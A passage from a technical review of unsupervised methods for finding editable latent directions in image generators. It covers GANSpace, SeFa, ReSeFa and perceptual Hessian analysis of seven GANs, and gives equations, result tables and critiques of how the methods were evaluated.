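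For a linear layer $y = b + Jz$, the covariance identity implies that the component $p_k$ is a left singular vector of $J$, with singular value $\sigma$ and right singular vector $v$. The coordinate is then $x_k = \sigma v^\top z$. With many samples, $q_k$ approaches $\sigma v / \sigma^2 = v/\sigma$, which is the right singular vector scaled so that adding it to $z$ moves the activations by one unit. Sampling isn't necessary in this case, and SeFa, another method from 2020, computes its directions from a layer's weights.

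In a nonlinear layer, the regression captures less of the variation. In the curved example above, the second component is the vertical axis, with coordinate $z_2 + z_1^2 - 1$. The regression gives $q = (0, 1/3)$, so a step meant to raise the output by one unit raises it by only a third of a unit. Two thirds of the coordinate's variance comes from $z_1^2$, which no fixed direction in $z$ can reproduce. Härkönen and colleagues found that the first linear layer of BigGAN gave more useful controls than later layers. In StyleGAN, PCA on $w$ also worked better than PCA on later activations followed by a transfer back to $w$.

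### Restricting an edit to some layers

Component 1 of the StyleGAN2 face model turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. Adding the offset at only some layers can reduce this mixing. When Härkönen and colleagues moved component 1 only at layers 0 to 2, the head still turned, but gender and identity changed less. Karras and colleagues had already linked these coarse layers to pose. Component 4 changed the lighting along with age and hairstyle, and restricting it to layers 5 to 17 changed the lighting with less effect on the other two.

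The published figures of Härkönen and colleagues label dozens of such edits, including these:

| Model | Component | Layers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 0 | all | gender |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 0 | 8 | makeup |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1 | all | rotation and gender |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1 | 0–2 | mostly rotation |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 10 | 7–8 | hair colour |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 20 | 6 | wrinkles |
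| StyleGAN2, cars | 0 | 0–4 | rotation |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 41 | 9–10 | add grass |
| StyleGAN2, horses | 3 | 3–4 | rider |
| BigGAN, Irish setters | 12 | all | zoom out |
| BigGAN | 62 | 3–14 | season |

Component 0 appears twice for faces, as "gender" at all layers and "makeup" at layer 8. So each label describes a component together with a range of layers, and PCA determines only the component.

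The BigGAN edits in the table that apply to only some layers required a small change to the generator. Normally every layer receives the same $z$. Härkönen and colleagues gave each layer its own copy, so that an edit could change some copies and not others. StyleGAN's training includes cases where layers receive different codes, but BigGAN's does not, and the BigGAN edits looked more entangled to the researchers. They still found edits that added clouds or changed the time of day.

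### What the leading components capture

In every model they examined, Härkönen and colleagues found large changes in geometry and viewpoint only in about the first 20 components. Later components kept the layout but changed the object's appearance, the background and details. In the face model, component 0 changed mainly gender, and component 1 added head rotation. Component 2 mixed rotation with age, gender and background.

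The variance is concentrated in the same way. For the face model, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85 per cent of it, the first 200 for 92.5 per cent and the first 400 for 98.5 per cent. To see how this affects the images, the researchers set the later coordinates of random faces to zero. The first 100 coordinates produced nearly all of a face's overall appearance, and the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone.

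Even so, some of the attributes people care about come well after the first 20 components. The smile edit in an earlier StyleGAN face model used component 44, applied only at layer 3. Component 37 controls the roundness of the face. Moves along it can be as long as 20 standard deviations either way, while moves beyond about two along the first ten or so components gave unrealistic images. One reason is that a standard deviation is a shorter distance along a later component.

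Härkönen and colleagues tested the split between layout and appearance on StyleGAN2's cats. They started from one cat and randomised some of its 512 principal coordinates while holding the rest fixed:

| Basis | First eight coordinates | Other 504 coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | fixed | random | pose and camera roughly constant, cat and background vary |
| Principal components | random | fixed | pose and camera vary, appearance roughly constant |
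| Random directions | fixed | random | almost everything changes |
| Random directions | random | fixed | almost nothing changes |

The first two rows are the most interesting because eight of the 512 numbers control most of the layout and little else. The comparison with random directions is less informative than it looks. Eight random perpendicular directions hold on average only 8/512 (1.6 per cent) of the variance, so randomising them could hardly have changed much. GANSpace partly makes up for this with a separate set of pictures, in which random directions are scaled up until their effects are easy to see. Each one still mixes pose with appearance.

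The split between geometry and appearance is also less clear for datasets of aligned photographs, such as the faces, where the first few components often change the person's identity as well as the pose. If all the training photographs share nearly the same framing, geometry accounts for less of the variance, so differences in appearance can rank higher.

PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Härkönen and colleagues tested for such dependence by measuring mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate provides about another. It was at most 0.3 bits for any pair, while each coordinate had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, so the coordinates were nearly independent. Each coordinate's distribution also had a single peak, with no separate cluster for attributes such as wearing glasses. However, near-independence doesn't imply that the components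 separate human attributes. The distributions looked almost Gaussian, and the principal coordinates of an exactly Gaussian distribution are always independent, whatever mixture of attributes each one controls.

### What the edits reveal about the training photographs

Some edits still changed unrelated features even when Härkönen and colleagues applied them to only some layers. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while a more family-oriented car appeared in woods or city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. The gender edit seemed to place the person in front of a microphone at the male extreme and made the picture more of a frontal portrait at the female extreme.

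The researchers suggested that marketing photographs show sports cars on open roads, and that a similar correlation in dog portraits explains the dogs' mouths. This is plausible, but they did not count such photographs in the training data. Another possible explanation for an entangled edit is that the generator can vary the two attributes separately, but along directions that PCA didn't return. For example, applying component 1 to only some layers largely separated rotation from gender.

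Other edits worked on some faces and not others. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and makeup and lipstick edits had little or no effect on male faces. When the researchers combined the gender component with an age component, they could produce every combination except a masculine little boy. They called these cases "disallowed combinations". A badly chosen axis is a less likely explanation here, because the same vector does add wrinkles to an adult. The generator responds differently at the child's code, presumably because the training data contained few or no wrinkled children. A user can discover such gaps without seeing the training photographs, although a single failed edit doesn't prove that no other code would give the missing combination.

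The training photographs also determine which axes PCA can find. None of the leading components of the StyleGAN2 face model moved the face sideways or up and down. The model was trained on FFHQ, a collection of photographs aligned so that every face is in about the same position. A generator that imitates these photographs won't vary the position either, so PCA has no variance in position to find. In BigGAN, by contrast, component 0 shifts the object across the picture and component 6 zooms.

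These BigGAN components came from pictures of huskies, but the shift and the zoom also worked on the other classes. In the cases Härkönen and colleagues tested, different classes had identical components. This would be expected if the class only adds a constant to the first layer's output, since PCA subtracts the mean. The same direction can still need different names in different classes, as with an edit that made pictures bluer, which looked like winter in some classes and night in others.

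### Sliders, layer ranges and names

People label the components by hand, using a program that Härkönen and colleagues built. It shows an image beside a slider for each component. A person moves a slider, watches the image, chooses the first and last layers for the edit, and types a name if the change is recognisable. The program saves the named directions for reuse, so people do this work once for each direction rather than once for each training image.

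Users find the sliders hard to interpret without the names. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to turn a starting face into a target face using between one and ten unlabelled sliders, which controlled the leading GANSpace components of a StyleGAN2 face model. Most people reported success, but each extra slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19 per cent and lowered the odds of a better interpretability rating by about 34 per cent. With plain sliders, people at first moved away from the target, apparently because they were trying each slider to see what it did.

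Dang and colleagues also tested sliders with five preview images along each. With the previews, people needed fewer actions but were not measurably faster or more accurate. The researchers concluded that previews help people choose a slider without necessarily helping them understand what it controls. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35 per cent asked for labels.

### Evidence from selected images

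The original evidence consists almost entirely of example images that the researchers chose. They did not ask outside viewers to describe edits without knowing the labels, and they did not count how many components had a recognisable effect. This is a serious gap because there are so many possible edits. A generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, and applying each of 512 components to each range gives 87,552 edits. Even if only one in a thousand looked clean, the researchers would have about 88 to choose from.

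The comparison with supervised methods has a similar weakness. Härkönen and colleagues showed six of their edits beside earlier ones found with labels or other supervision. The zoom and head pose edits looked very close to the supervised versions. The smile edit was more entangled, and also removed a microphone and some hair. But they found the matching components by searching by hand for known targets. The comparison therefore shows that similar directions exist among the components, but not that someone without a target would notice them. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer asked how many directions the team had considered before picking one for glasses, and called the process manual, subjective and tedious.

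Another reviewer raised a more basic doubt about whether PCA contributes anything beyond the restriction to certain layers. Random directions, or the plain coordinates of $w$, might look just as interpretable if applied to only a few layers. The paper has no such comparison, and the reviewer still recommended rejection after reading the authors' reply. According to the decision summary for Härkönen and colleagues' paper, the conference accepted it anyway on the grounds that PCA directions are reasonable and work in practice.

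Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) later provided part of the missing comparison in *StyleSpace Analysis*, which studied the individual channel settings that each layer of StyleGAN2 computes from $w$. They report that changing a single coordinate of $w$ usually affects several attributes, even when the change is made at only one layer. This is evidence against the idea that single coordinates would work as well as PCA, although they did not compare the two directly.

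Wu and colleagues measured the entanglement of GANSpace edits. They edited faces until a classifier's output for the target attribute rose by a set amount, then recorded how much the outputs for other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, adjusting a single channel disturbed other attributes less than the GANSpace edit did, at every strength they tried. The GANSpace lipstick edit lightened the face, and the grey-hair edit aged it. InterFaceGAN, a supervised method, also disturbed other attributes more than the single channels did and sometimes changed the person's identity, even though it uses about 20,000 labelled examples per attribute. The test covers only three attributes, and the classifiers may confuse attributes that often occur together.

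*StyleFlow* (2020) compared GANSpace with its own method, which learns from labelled attributes. It showed one GANSpace edit that turned a woman into a man and a lighting edit that failed, and attributed these failures to GANSpace adding the same straight-line offset for every face. These are again selected examples, and they come from the developers of a competing method.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits in StyleGAN2 look good but can be highly entangled. They then tried replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates and does not rank directions by variance. With 100 components, it found edits for body weight, brightness and background that PCA had not, and the edits looked less entangled. The improvement was slight in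 a smaller GAN.

Palaev and colleagues' numerical evidence is hard to interpret. They measured the Fréchet inception distance between 1,000 images before and after random edits of up to three units either way, and got 25.3 for PCA and 20.1 for independent component analysis (ICA). Lower scores mean more similar images, so an edit with no effect would score best, and ICA's lower score may partly mean that its edits change less. The stronger finding is that both methods found pose, age, skin colour and smile edits in two GANs of very different size, although the researchers again identified the edits by eye.

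At least one line of research that used GANSpace has since replaced it. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) builds on a method whose original experiments used GANSpace to control StyleGAN. It describes the PCA directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, and switches to SliderSpace, which automatically produces named controls for diffusion models. The switch also replaced StyleGAN with a generator whose images are much more realistic and varied.

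## Directions read from the first layer's weights: SeFa

GANSpace has to draw samples in StyleGAN because the mapping network is nonlinear, so no single matrix describes it. In most GANs, though, the code enters the image-building part of the generator through a linear layer, which is completely described by its weights. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) takes its directions straight from those weights. Its method, SeFa (short for "semantic factorization"), uses no samples and takes less than a second per model.

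### Deriving the directions

The first layer computes $y = Az + b$, where $A$ is its weight matrix and $b$ a constant vector. Moving the code a distance $\alpha$ along a unit vector $n$ gives

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n .$$

The added term $\alpha A n$ does not contain $z$, so the move shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every image. If $An = 0$, the image does not change at all. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the unit vector that makes $An$ longest:

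$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \|An\|^2 .$$

The matrix $A$ is the Jacobian of the first layer, and the solution is its leading right singular vector. The next directions are the other right singular vectors, in order of decreasing singular value. SeFa computes these vectors as the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$.

SeFa therefore applies the method of Ramesh, Choi and LeCun to only the first layer instead of the whole generator. This layer is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every code, and the directions are global without any averaging.

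SeFa's drawback is that it ignores all later layers. In the first version of their paper, Shen and Zhou stated their assumption that a large change in $y$ leads to a large change in the image. Later layers can make this false. Suppose $A$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and the later layers then multiply them by 0.1 and 2. SeFa ranks the first coordinate higher, but a unit step along it changes the image by only 0.3, compared with 2 for the second. How much of SeFa's ranking still holds for the images real GANs produce has to be measured.

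Wei and colleagues showed that SeFa's directions make the columns of the Jacobian exactly perpendicular after the first layer, which minimizes their own penalty when it covers only that layer. The columns may not stay perpendicular after later layers. In a GAN trained on simple rendered scenes, SeFa separated the object's horizontal and vertical positions but mixed its colour with its shape.

### Grouping the layers of StyleGAN

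In StyleGAN, every layer of the synthesis network applies its own affine map to $w$, so there are many "first" layers. Shen and Zhou stack the weight matrices of the layers they want to study into one tall matrix. Its $A^\top A$ is the sum of the separate products,

$$A^\top A = \sum_l A_l^\top A_l ,$$

so a direction ranks high if its squared effects on those layers add up to a large number. Before the decomposition they also rescale each row of $A$ to unit length, so that every output channel counts equally. Strictly speaking, the directions are therefore singular vectors of a rescaled Jacobian.

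Shen and Zhou split the layers into a bottom group (0–1), a middle group (2–5) and a top group (6 and above). They then asked ten annotators to judge the first 50 directions from each group, using 2,000 generated images for each of five datasets. The table lists one example direction for each group, followed by the published counts:

| Dataset | Bottom layers | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|
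| Anime faces | pose, 12/12 | eye size, 26/26 | drawing style, 38/50 |
| Cats | posture, 14/15 | zoom, 21/28 | fur colour, 47/50 |
| Cars | orientation, 10/10 | shape, 16/22 | colour, 22/34 |
| Churches | vertical position, 15/15 | exterior shape, 18/26 | wall colour, 48/50 |
| Streetscapes | viewpoint, 9/9 | trees, 12/18 | weather, 15/36 |

The original caption probably swaps the definitions of the two numbers. It says the first counts the directions that obviously changed the image and the second counts those that were semantically meaningful. For the top layer on streetscapes, that would mean 36 directions were meaningful but only 15 made an obvious change, and it is hard to see how people could recognise the meaning of so many changes that weren't obvious. The first number is also never larger than the second. If the definitions are swapped, 36 directions visibly changed the streets and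 15 of those were meaningful.

Of the 750 directions, the annotators found either 323 or 401 meaningful (43 or 53 per cent), depending on the reading. The share was about a quarter in the bottom layers on either reading, and 68 or 88 per cent in the top layers. The study did not include random directions for comparison, and its single count per group doesn't show how far the ten annotators agreed.

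### Re-scoring against a supervised method

InterFaceGAN fits a linear boundary between labelled groups, such as generated faces with and without glasses, and moves codes perpendicular to that boundary. Shen and Zhou compared it with SeFa on PGGAN, an older GAN without a mapping network, trained on celebrity faces. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction and used a separately trained classifier to measure how five attributes changed. Each cell shows the change for SeFa, then for InterFaceGAN:

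| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 / 0.53 | −0.11 / −0.06 | −0.07 / −0.09 | 0.02 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.08 | −0.13 / −0.07 |
| Age | −0.07 / −0.03 | −0.25 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.10 / −0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.02 / −0.01 | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.46 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.24 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
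| Smile | 0.03 / −0.01 | −0.03 / −0.07 | 0.15 / 0.03 | −0.16 / −0.01 | 0.42 / 0.60 |

For pose, SeFa did almost as well as the supervised method, InterFaceGAN. Its gender direction was much more entangled, raising the age score by 0.46 compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN. Its age direction lowered the gender score. If these effects added up, combining the age direction with 0.45 times the gender direction would leave gender unchanged and raise age by about 0.55. The two directions together may therefore allow a fairly clean age edit, which neither provides alone.

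SeFa computes its directions without labels, but labels helped to name them for the comparison with InterFaceGAN. In the first version of the paper, Shen and Zhou matched InterFaceGAN's direction for each attribute to the eigenvector at the smallest cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them). In PGGAN, the distance was 0.04 (about 16 degrees) for pose and 0.69 (about 72 degrees) for smiling. The match for smiling is weak, since a random direction in 512 dimensions would typically lie about 0.86 from the nearest of 512 perpendicular axes.

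SeFa can also find changes for which nobody has trained a classifier. In the same face model, it found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness.

### Why SeFa missed the eyeglasses

SeFa's rows for gender and glasses are identical because both attributes were matched to the same eigenvector. Moving along it raises the gender score by 0.55 and the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou conclude that SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses. They explain that glasses are too small a variation for its objective, which selects large ones.

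Glasses are the clearest example of why the size of a change is a poor proxy for its meaning. People notice at once whether someone is wearing them, but they cover only a small part of the picture, while turning the head shifts almost every edge in the face. SeFa's objective adds up squared changes in the first layer and has no term for what people notice.

But a low rank can't be the whole explanation. Smiling also changes only a small area, and its eigenvector was number 20 in PGGAN (counting from 0), but SeFa found a direction that raised the smile score by 0.42. Shen and Zhou searched all the eigenvectors for glasses, so they should have found a separate glasses axis even far down the list. The change is probably spread over several eigenvectors. One reason may be that small singular values often lie close together, so their vectors can mix. Another is that SeFa's axes must be perpendicular,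 while the supervised directions for glasses and gender overlap. Even InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed gender more than glasses.

Shen and Zhou also write that age and glasses share a direction because older people in the training data are more likely to wear glasses. In their PGGAN table, however, gender and glasses share a direction. Age and glasses shared an eigenvector in the StyleGAN results of the paper's first version. SeFa does not always fail on glasses, since the published pictures include eyeglasses edits on StyleGAN, and SeFa removed glasses from real photographs.

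Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, changed the measure of size so that small features could rank high. A user draws a rough box around, say, the mouth in one generated image. The method, ReSeFa, computes the Jacobian of the whole generator and splits its rows into $J_f$, for pixels inside the box, and $J_b$, for pixels outside. It then maximises

$$\frac{n^\top J_f^\top J_f\, n}{n^\top J_b^\top J_b\, n}.$$

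Suppose that turning the head produces a squared change of 4 inside the box and 96 outside, while lipstick produces 3 inside and 1 outside. The head turn has the larger total change, 100 compared with 4, but lipstick has the larger ratio of inside to outside change, 3 compared with about 0.04.

In StyleGAN2, ReSeFa found directions for lipstick, nose size, closing the mouth and closing the eyes, and these directions also worked on other faces. But Zhu and colleagues found it hard to discover global changes such as head pose, even with a large box. ReSeFa also could not edit one eye without the other. The box also requires a little human guidance, because someone has to decide which part of the picture matters.

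### Is SeFa just PCA?

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argued that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights. PCA would treat the $d$ rows of $A$ as samples and subtract their mean $m$ before computing the covariance matrix $C_A$, whereas SeFa does not subtract it. The exact relation is

$$A^\top A = (d-1)\,C_A + d\,m m^\top ,$$

so the two methods agree if the rows average to nearly zero. If they do not, the results can differ completely. Take a layer with the rows $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. A unit step along the first axis moves the output by $(3, 3)$, and a step along the second moves it by $(1, -1)$, so SeFa ranks the first axis higher. The mean row is $(3, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. PCA then assigns all the variance to the second axis and none to the first.

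Zhang and Schomaker also argued that SeFa and GANSpace give almost identical results when GANSpace has enough samples. They tested this on DiverGAN, which generates images from text descriptions. The first four directions from each method produced nearly the same changes in pictures of birds and everyday scenes, though some directions had the opposite sign. However, their version of GANSpace ran PCA on 10,000 outputs of the first linear layer, where the covariance identity already implies that the two methods agree, apart from sampling error and SeFa's rescaling of the rows.

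The argument doesn't carry over to StyleGAN, where GANSpace runs PCA on $w$ before $w$ reaches the weights that SeFa decomposes. GANSpace ranks a direction by how much $w$ varies along it, while SeFa ranks it by how strongly the layers respond to a unit step. Neither quantity determines the other. In the first version of their paper, Shen and Zhou ran PCA on 500,000 samples from StyleGAN. PCA's component 9 and SeFa's eigenvector 1 were the closest matches to InterFaceGAN's pose direction.

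Shen and Zhou, who developed SeFa, also compared the quality of its edits with GANSpace's in StyleGAN. SeFa did modestly better, scoring 0.38 to GANSpace's 0.33 in the re-scoring test, and users preferred its edits 59 per cent of the time. It also better preserved the person's identity and skin colour when turning a head. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022), which proposes a competing method, compared the first ten directions from SeFa and GANSpace in StyleGAN2. Both methods changed attributes such as gender, age and eyeglasses together with the background, position or highlights.

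### From GAN weights to attention weights

*Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) adapts SeFa to diffusion models. It uses a self-attention layer, which lets each part of an image draw on information from the other parts. Three weight matrices in this layer turn each part's features into queries, keys and values. The method multiplies each matrix by its transpose, sums the three products, and uses the eigenvectors of the sum as directions. In a face model, the leading eigenvectors changed global attributes such as age and gender, and later ones changed smaller regions. The method took 3 seconds, while the fastest alternative tested took 79.

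The mathematical justification is weaker than SeFa's because attention is not linear. How much one part draws on another depends on the features. Anand and colleagues remove this dependence by assuming that the features' covariance is close to the identity and that the matrix of attention weights behaves roughly like one with perpendicular columns of unit length. They also transpose the value matrix between one line of the derivation and the next, which generally changes the eigenvectors. The example edits are therefore better evidence for these directions than the derivation.

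## Measuring image change along each axis in seven GANs

GANSpace and SeFa analyze only the early part of the generator, so neither measures how much the finished image changes. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun measured this change in pixel values, which are a poor guide to what people notice. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) instead measured the distance between images using the features of a vision network. They used this distance to calculate how fast the image changes along each axis of seven GANs, and they showed some of the changes to 185 people.

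### From image distance to latent axes

Blurring a photograph changes its pixel values only a little, yet people see a large change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, gave this example when they introduced the distance that Wang and Ponce later used, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS runs both images through a trained vision network and compares the activations at several layers. At each position $p$ in layer $l$, it rescales the list of channel activations to unit length, which gives a vector $\hat y^l_p$. The distance between images $x$ and $x_0$ is

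$$\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \left\| a_l \odot \left(\hat y^l_p(x) - \hat y^l_p(x_0)\right) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $N_l$ is the number of positions, $a_l$ holds one weight per channel, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

To test such distances, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and asked which of two distorted versions was closer to it. Without fitted weights, distances from three networks trained to classify images matched people's choices 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for pixel distance. A person would have scored about 74 per cent, since people disagree with each other. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, so LPIPS measures low-level similarity, and nobody fitted it to judgments about age or identity.

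Better distances than LPIPS now exist. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) found that doubling the image resolution lowered the correlation between LPIPS and human scores from 0.76 to 0.66 on a standard test set. The correlation between human scores and the main term of their distance, JLD, stayed at about 0.85.

Wang and Ponce define the distance $d$ between two codes as the distance between the images they produce. If we fix a code $z_0$ and take a small step $\delta$, the squared distance is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and no linear term. What remains is quadratic:

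$$d^2(z_0, z_0 + \delta) \approx \delta^\top H \delta .$$

The LPIPS formula is already a sum of squares, so it serves as $d^2$. Let $\varphi(x)$ be one long vector of all the rescaled and weighted activations for image $x$, with the factors $1/\sqrt{N_l}$ included. The formula then becomes $\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_0)\|^2$, and

$$H = J^\top J, \qquad J = \text{the Jacobian of } \varphi(G(z)) .$$

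The matrix $H$ is again the pullback metric, now with a vision network attached to the end of the generator. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $J$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is a squared singular value. If an eigenvalue is 100, a small step along that axis moves the image's features ten times as far as it moves the code.

For the larger models, Wang and Ponce computed the leading eigenvectors with Lanczos iteration, which is related to power iteration and also needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Computing half of StyleGAN2's 512 eigenvectors took 149 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

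### When the distance changes the ranking

Written out in full, the matrix is

$$H = J_G^\top \left(J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi\right) J_G ,$$

where $J_G$ is the generator's Jacobian and $J_\varphi$ that of the vision network. The middle factor determines how much each kind of pixel change counts. For pixel distance it is the identity, so every change of the same size counts equally.

Saini and colleagues compared several distances around one photograph, using blur and a colour change with equal pixel energy. Under JLD, the colour change had to be 2.33 times as large as the blur to produce the same distance. The ratio was 1.61 for LPIPS and 1.06 for pixel error. Suppose one latent direction shifts the colours, another blurs the image, and a step along the colour direction changes the pixels twice as much as a step along the blur direction. The colour direction would rank first under pixel error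 and LPIPS, but the blur direction would rank first under JLD, because $2/2.33$ is less than one.

In the image GANs, the choice of distance measure made little difference overall. Wang and Ponce recomputed $H$ at 100 codes each in BigGAN, PGGAN and StyleGAN2, using pixel error and then SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The entries of the new matrices had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those from LPIPS. Wang and Ponce attribute this to the generator's layers affecting $H$ more than the distance measure does.

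A different image distance could still change the order of neighbouring axes. At one point in the BigGAN analysis, eigenvalues 3 to 6 (counting from 0) were 17.6, 8.3, 7.4 and 5.6. Each of these axes moves the image at most 1.5 times as far as the next, so a distance that weighted one kind of change 1.6 times as heavily as another could swap neighbouring axes.

The choice of distance measure matters much more for sound. In a GAN that generates piano recordings, Wang and Ponce compared the error between waveforms with the error between spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. The entries of the two resulting matrices had a correlation of only 0.53. Reaching 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues took 17 of the 100 directions with waveforms and two with spectrograms.

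Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, object to ordinary vision features for a different reason. Pixel changes too small for people to see can strongly affect these features, and so also affect the pullback metric computed from them. Zaher et al. therefore use vision networks trained to resist such changes. They search for a small edit that changes a classifier's decision, and an optimiser can exploit the weakness directly. Computing eigenvectors involves no such search, but an axis could still rank high because of a change people can't see, so human tests are necessary.

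### A few fast axes and many slow ones

Wang and Ponce computed $H$ at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each GAN. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Since they are squares, the fastest axis moves the image roughly 300 to 100,000 times as far as the slowest. The table gives the number of directions that account for 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, and a measure of agreement between codes explained below:

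| Model | Dimensions | Directions for 99% | Mean log correlation between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, fashion | 120 | 17 | 0.920 |
| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 297 | 0.984 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 0.934 |
| BigBiGAN | 120 | 21 | 0.986 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 0.928 |
| StyleGAN, faces, $z$ | 512 | 12 | 0.638 |
| StyleGAN, faces, W space | 512 | 124 | 0.878 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, $z$ | 512 | 7 | 0.616 |
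| StyleGAN2, faces, W space | 512 | 153 | 0.891 |

The BigGAN figures cover both the random code and the 128 numbers that specify the class. When Wang and Ponce analysed these halves separately, they needed 8 directions to reach 99 per cent in the class half and 29 in the random code.

In StyleGAN, image change is much more uneven across directions in $z$ than in W space, so much of the unevenness must come from the mapping network. This fits with GANSpace, which finds useful directions from the variance of $w$ alone.

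The leading axes often had recognisable effects. In BigGAN, they changed the direction of an animal's head, its size and its distance from the camera, while later axes altered the background, the shading or details too small to name. The face models shared axes for head direction, gender and age, although they had different architectures and, in some cases, different training photographs. Wang and Ponce suggest that face photographs may vary mainly in these ways, in which case the eigenvectors amount to a nonlinear PCA of the data.

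### Why random directions look alike

If the axes are so unequal, someone who tries random directions should presumably notice. Wang and Ponce showed why they usually don't. The rate of change along a unit direction $v$, $\alpha(v) = v^\top H v$, is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A random direction puts a little weight on every eigenvector, so the extremes average out. In $n$ dimensions, the variance of these rates is

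$$\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) = \frac{2}{n+2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) .$$

If a space has 256 dimensions, with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 246 close to zero, the rates of image change along random directions average 3.9, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Almost every random direction therefore produces a moderate change. Testing random directions doesn't reveal that, by this measure, the image changes about 25 times faster than average along ten axes and hardly at all along the rest. Wang and Ponce call this an "illusion of isotropy".

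The same arithmetic may explain why StyleGAN2's singular values remain unequal despite the training term that pushes them together. That term penalises differences between random directions. These differences are small even when the eigenvalues vary enormously, so Wang and Ponce expect the term to have a limited effect.

### Do the fast axes stay fast?

To compare two codes, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at the first code and measured the rate of image change along each one at the second. They then correlated the logarithms of these rates with the logarithms of the second code's eigenvalues. They did not compare the angles between eigenvectors, because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can mix.

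The mean correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN and 0.87 to 0.89 in the W spaces of the face models. Axes that change the image strongly at one code therefore usually do so at other codes. This justifies averaging $H$ over many codes and using the eigenvectors of the average as global directions. In the curved example above, the leading input direction tilts 9 degrees one way or the other depending on the code. These tilts cancel in the average of $J^\top J$, which is $\mathrm{diag}(13, 1)$, so the global axis is the first coordinate axis.

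The high correlations are weaker evidence that an axis keeps its meaning. Suppose the ten axes along which the image changes fastest swap ranks between one face and the next. Their eigenvalues might differ by a factor of ten, while the whole spectrum covers a factor of a million, so the logarithmic correlation would barely fall. Without the logarithms, the mean correlation in BigGAN was 0.66. A high logarithmic correlation is therefore compatible with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that the leading vector changes different attributes in different faces, and with Choi and colleagues' finding that W space is warped.

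Wang and Ponce point out that the measure also depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. More equal eigenvalues tend to lower the correlation, and if they were all equal everywhere, it would be undefined even though every code had the same $H$. This effect can't explain the low correlations for StyleGAN's $z$, because the eigenvalues there are less equal than in W space.

### Layers that stretch the same directions

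The Jacobian of the generator is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so the stretching multiplies when the layers stretch the same direction. If five layers each stretch one direction by 3 and leave another unchanged, the first ends up 243 times as long as the second, and its eigenvalue is about 59,000 times as large. If the layers stretch different directions, the effects partly cancel. SeFa's ranking is useful only if the layers mostly stretch the same directions.

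In BigGAN, Wang and Ponce computed the eigenvectors of $H$ for the first convolutional block and measured how strongly the other layers amplified each one. The later layers also strongly amplified the directions that the first block amplified most.

As a control, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the architecture and the distribution of weights but destroys the arrangement that training produced. Later layers then no longer favoured the directions that the early layers stretched, so this alignment must come from training. In most of the shuffled GANs, the eigenvalues also fell off more slowly and the largest one was smaller. The shuffled GANs gave mixed results on whether different codes agree, partly because the correlation depends on the spread of eigenvalues.

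Wang and Ponce argue that this alignment connects the earlier methods. If all the layers stretch the same directions, SeFa and GANSpace should find axes in the early layers similar to those that Ramesh and colleagues found from the whole generator. The argument is weakest for GANSpace in StyleGAN, because the layer-by-layer test in BigGAN can't show whether the directions along which $w$ varies most are also the ones the synthesis network stretches most.

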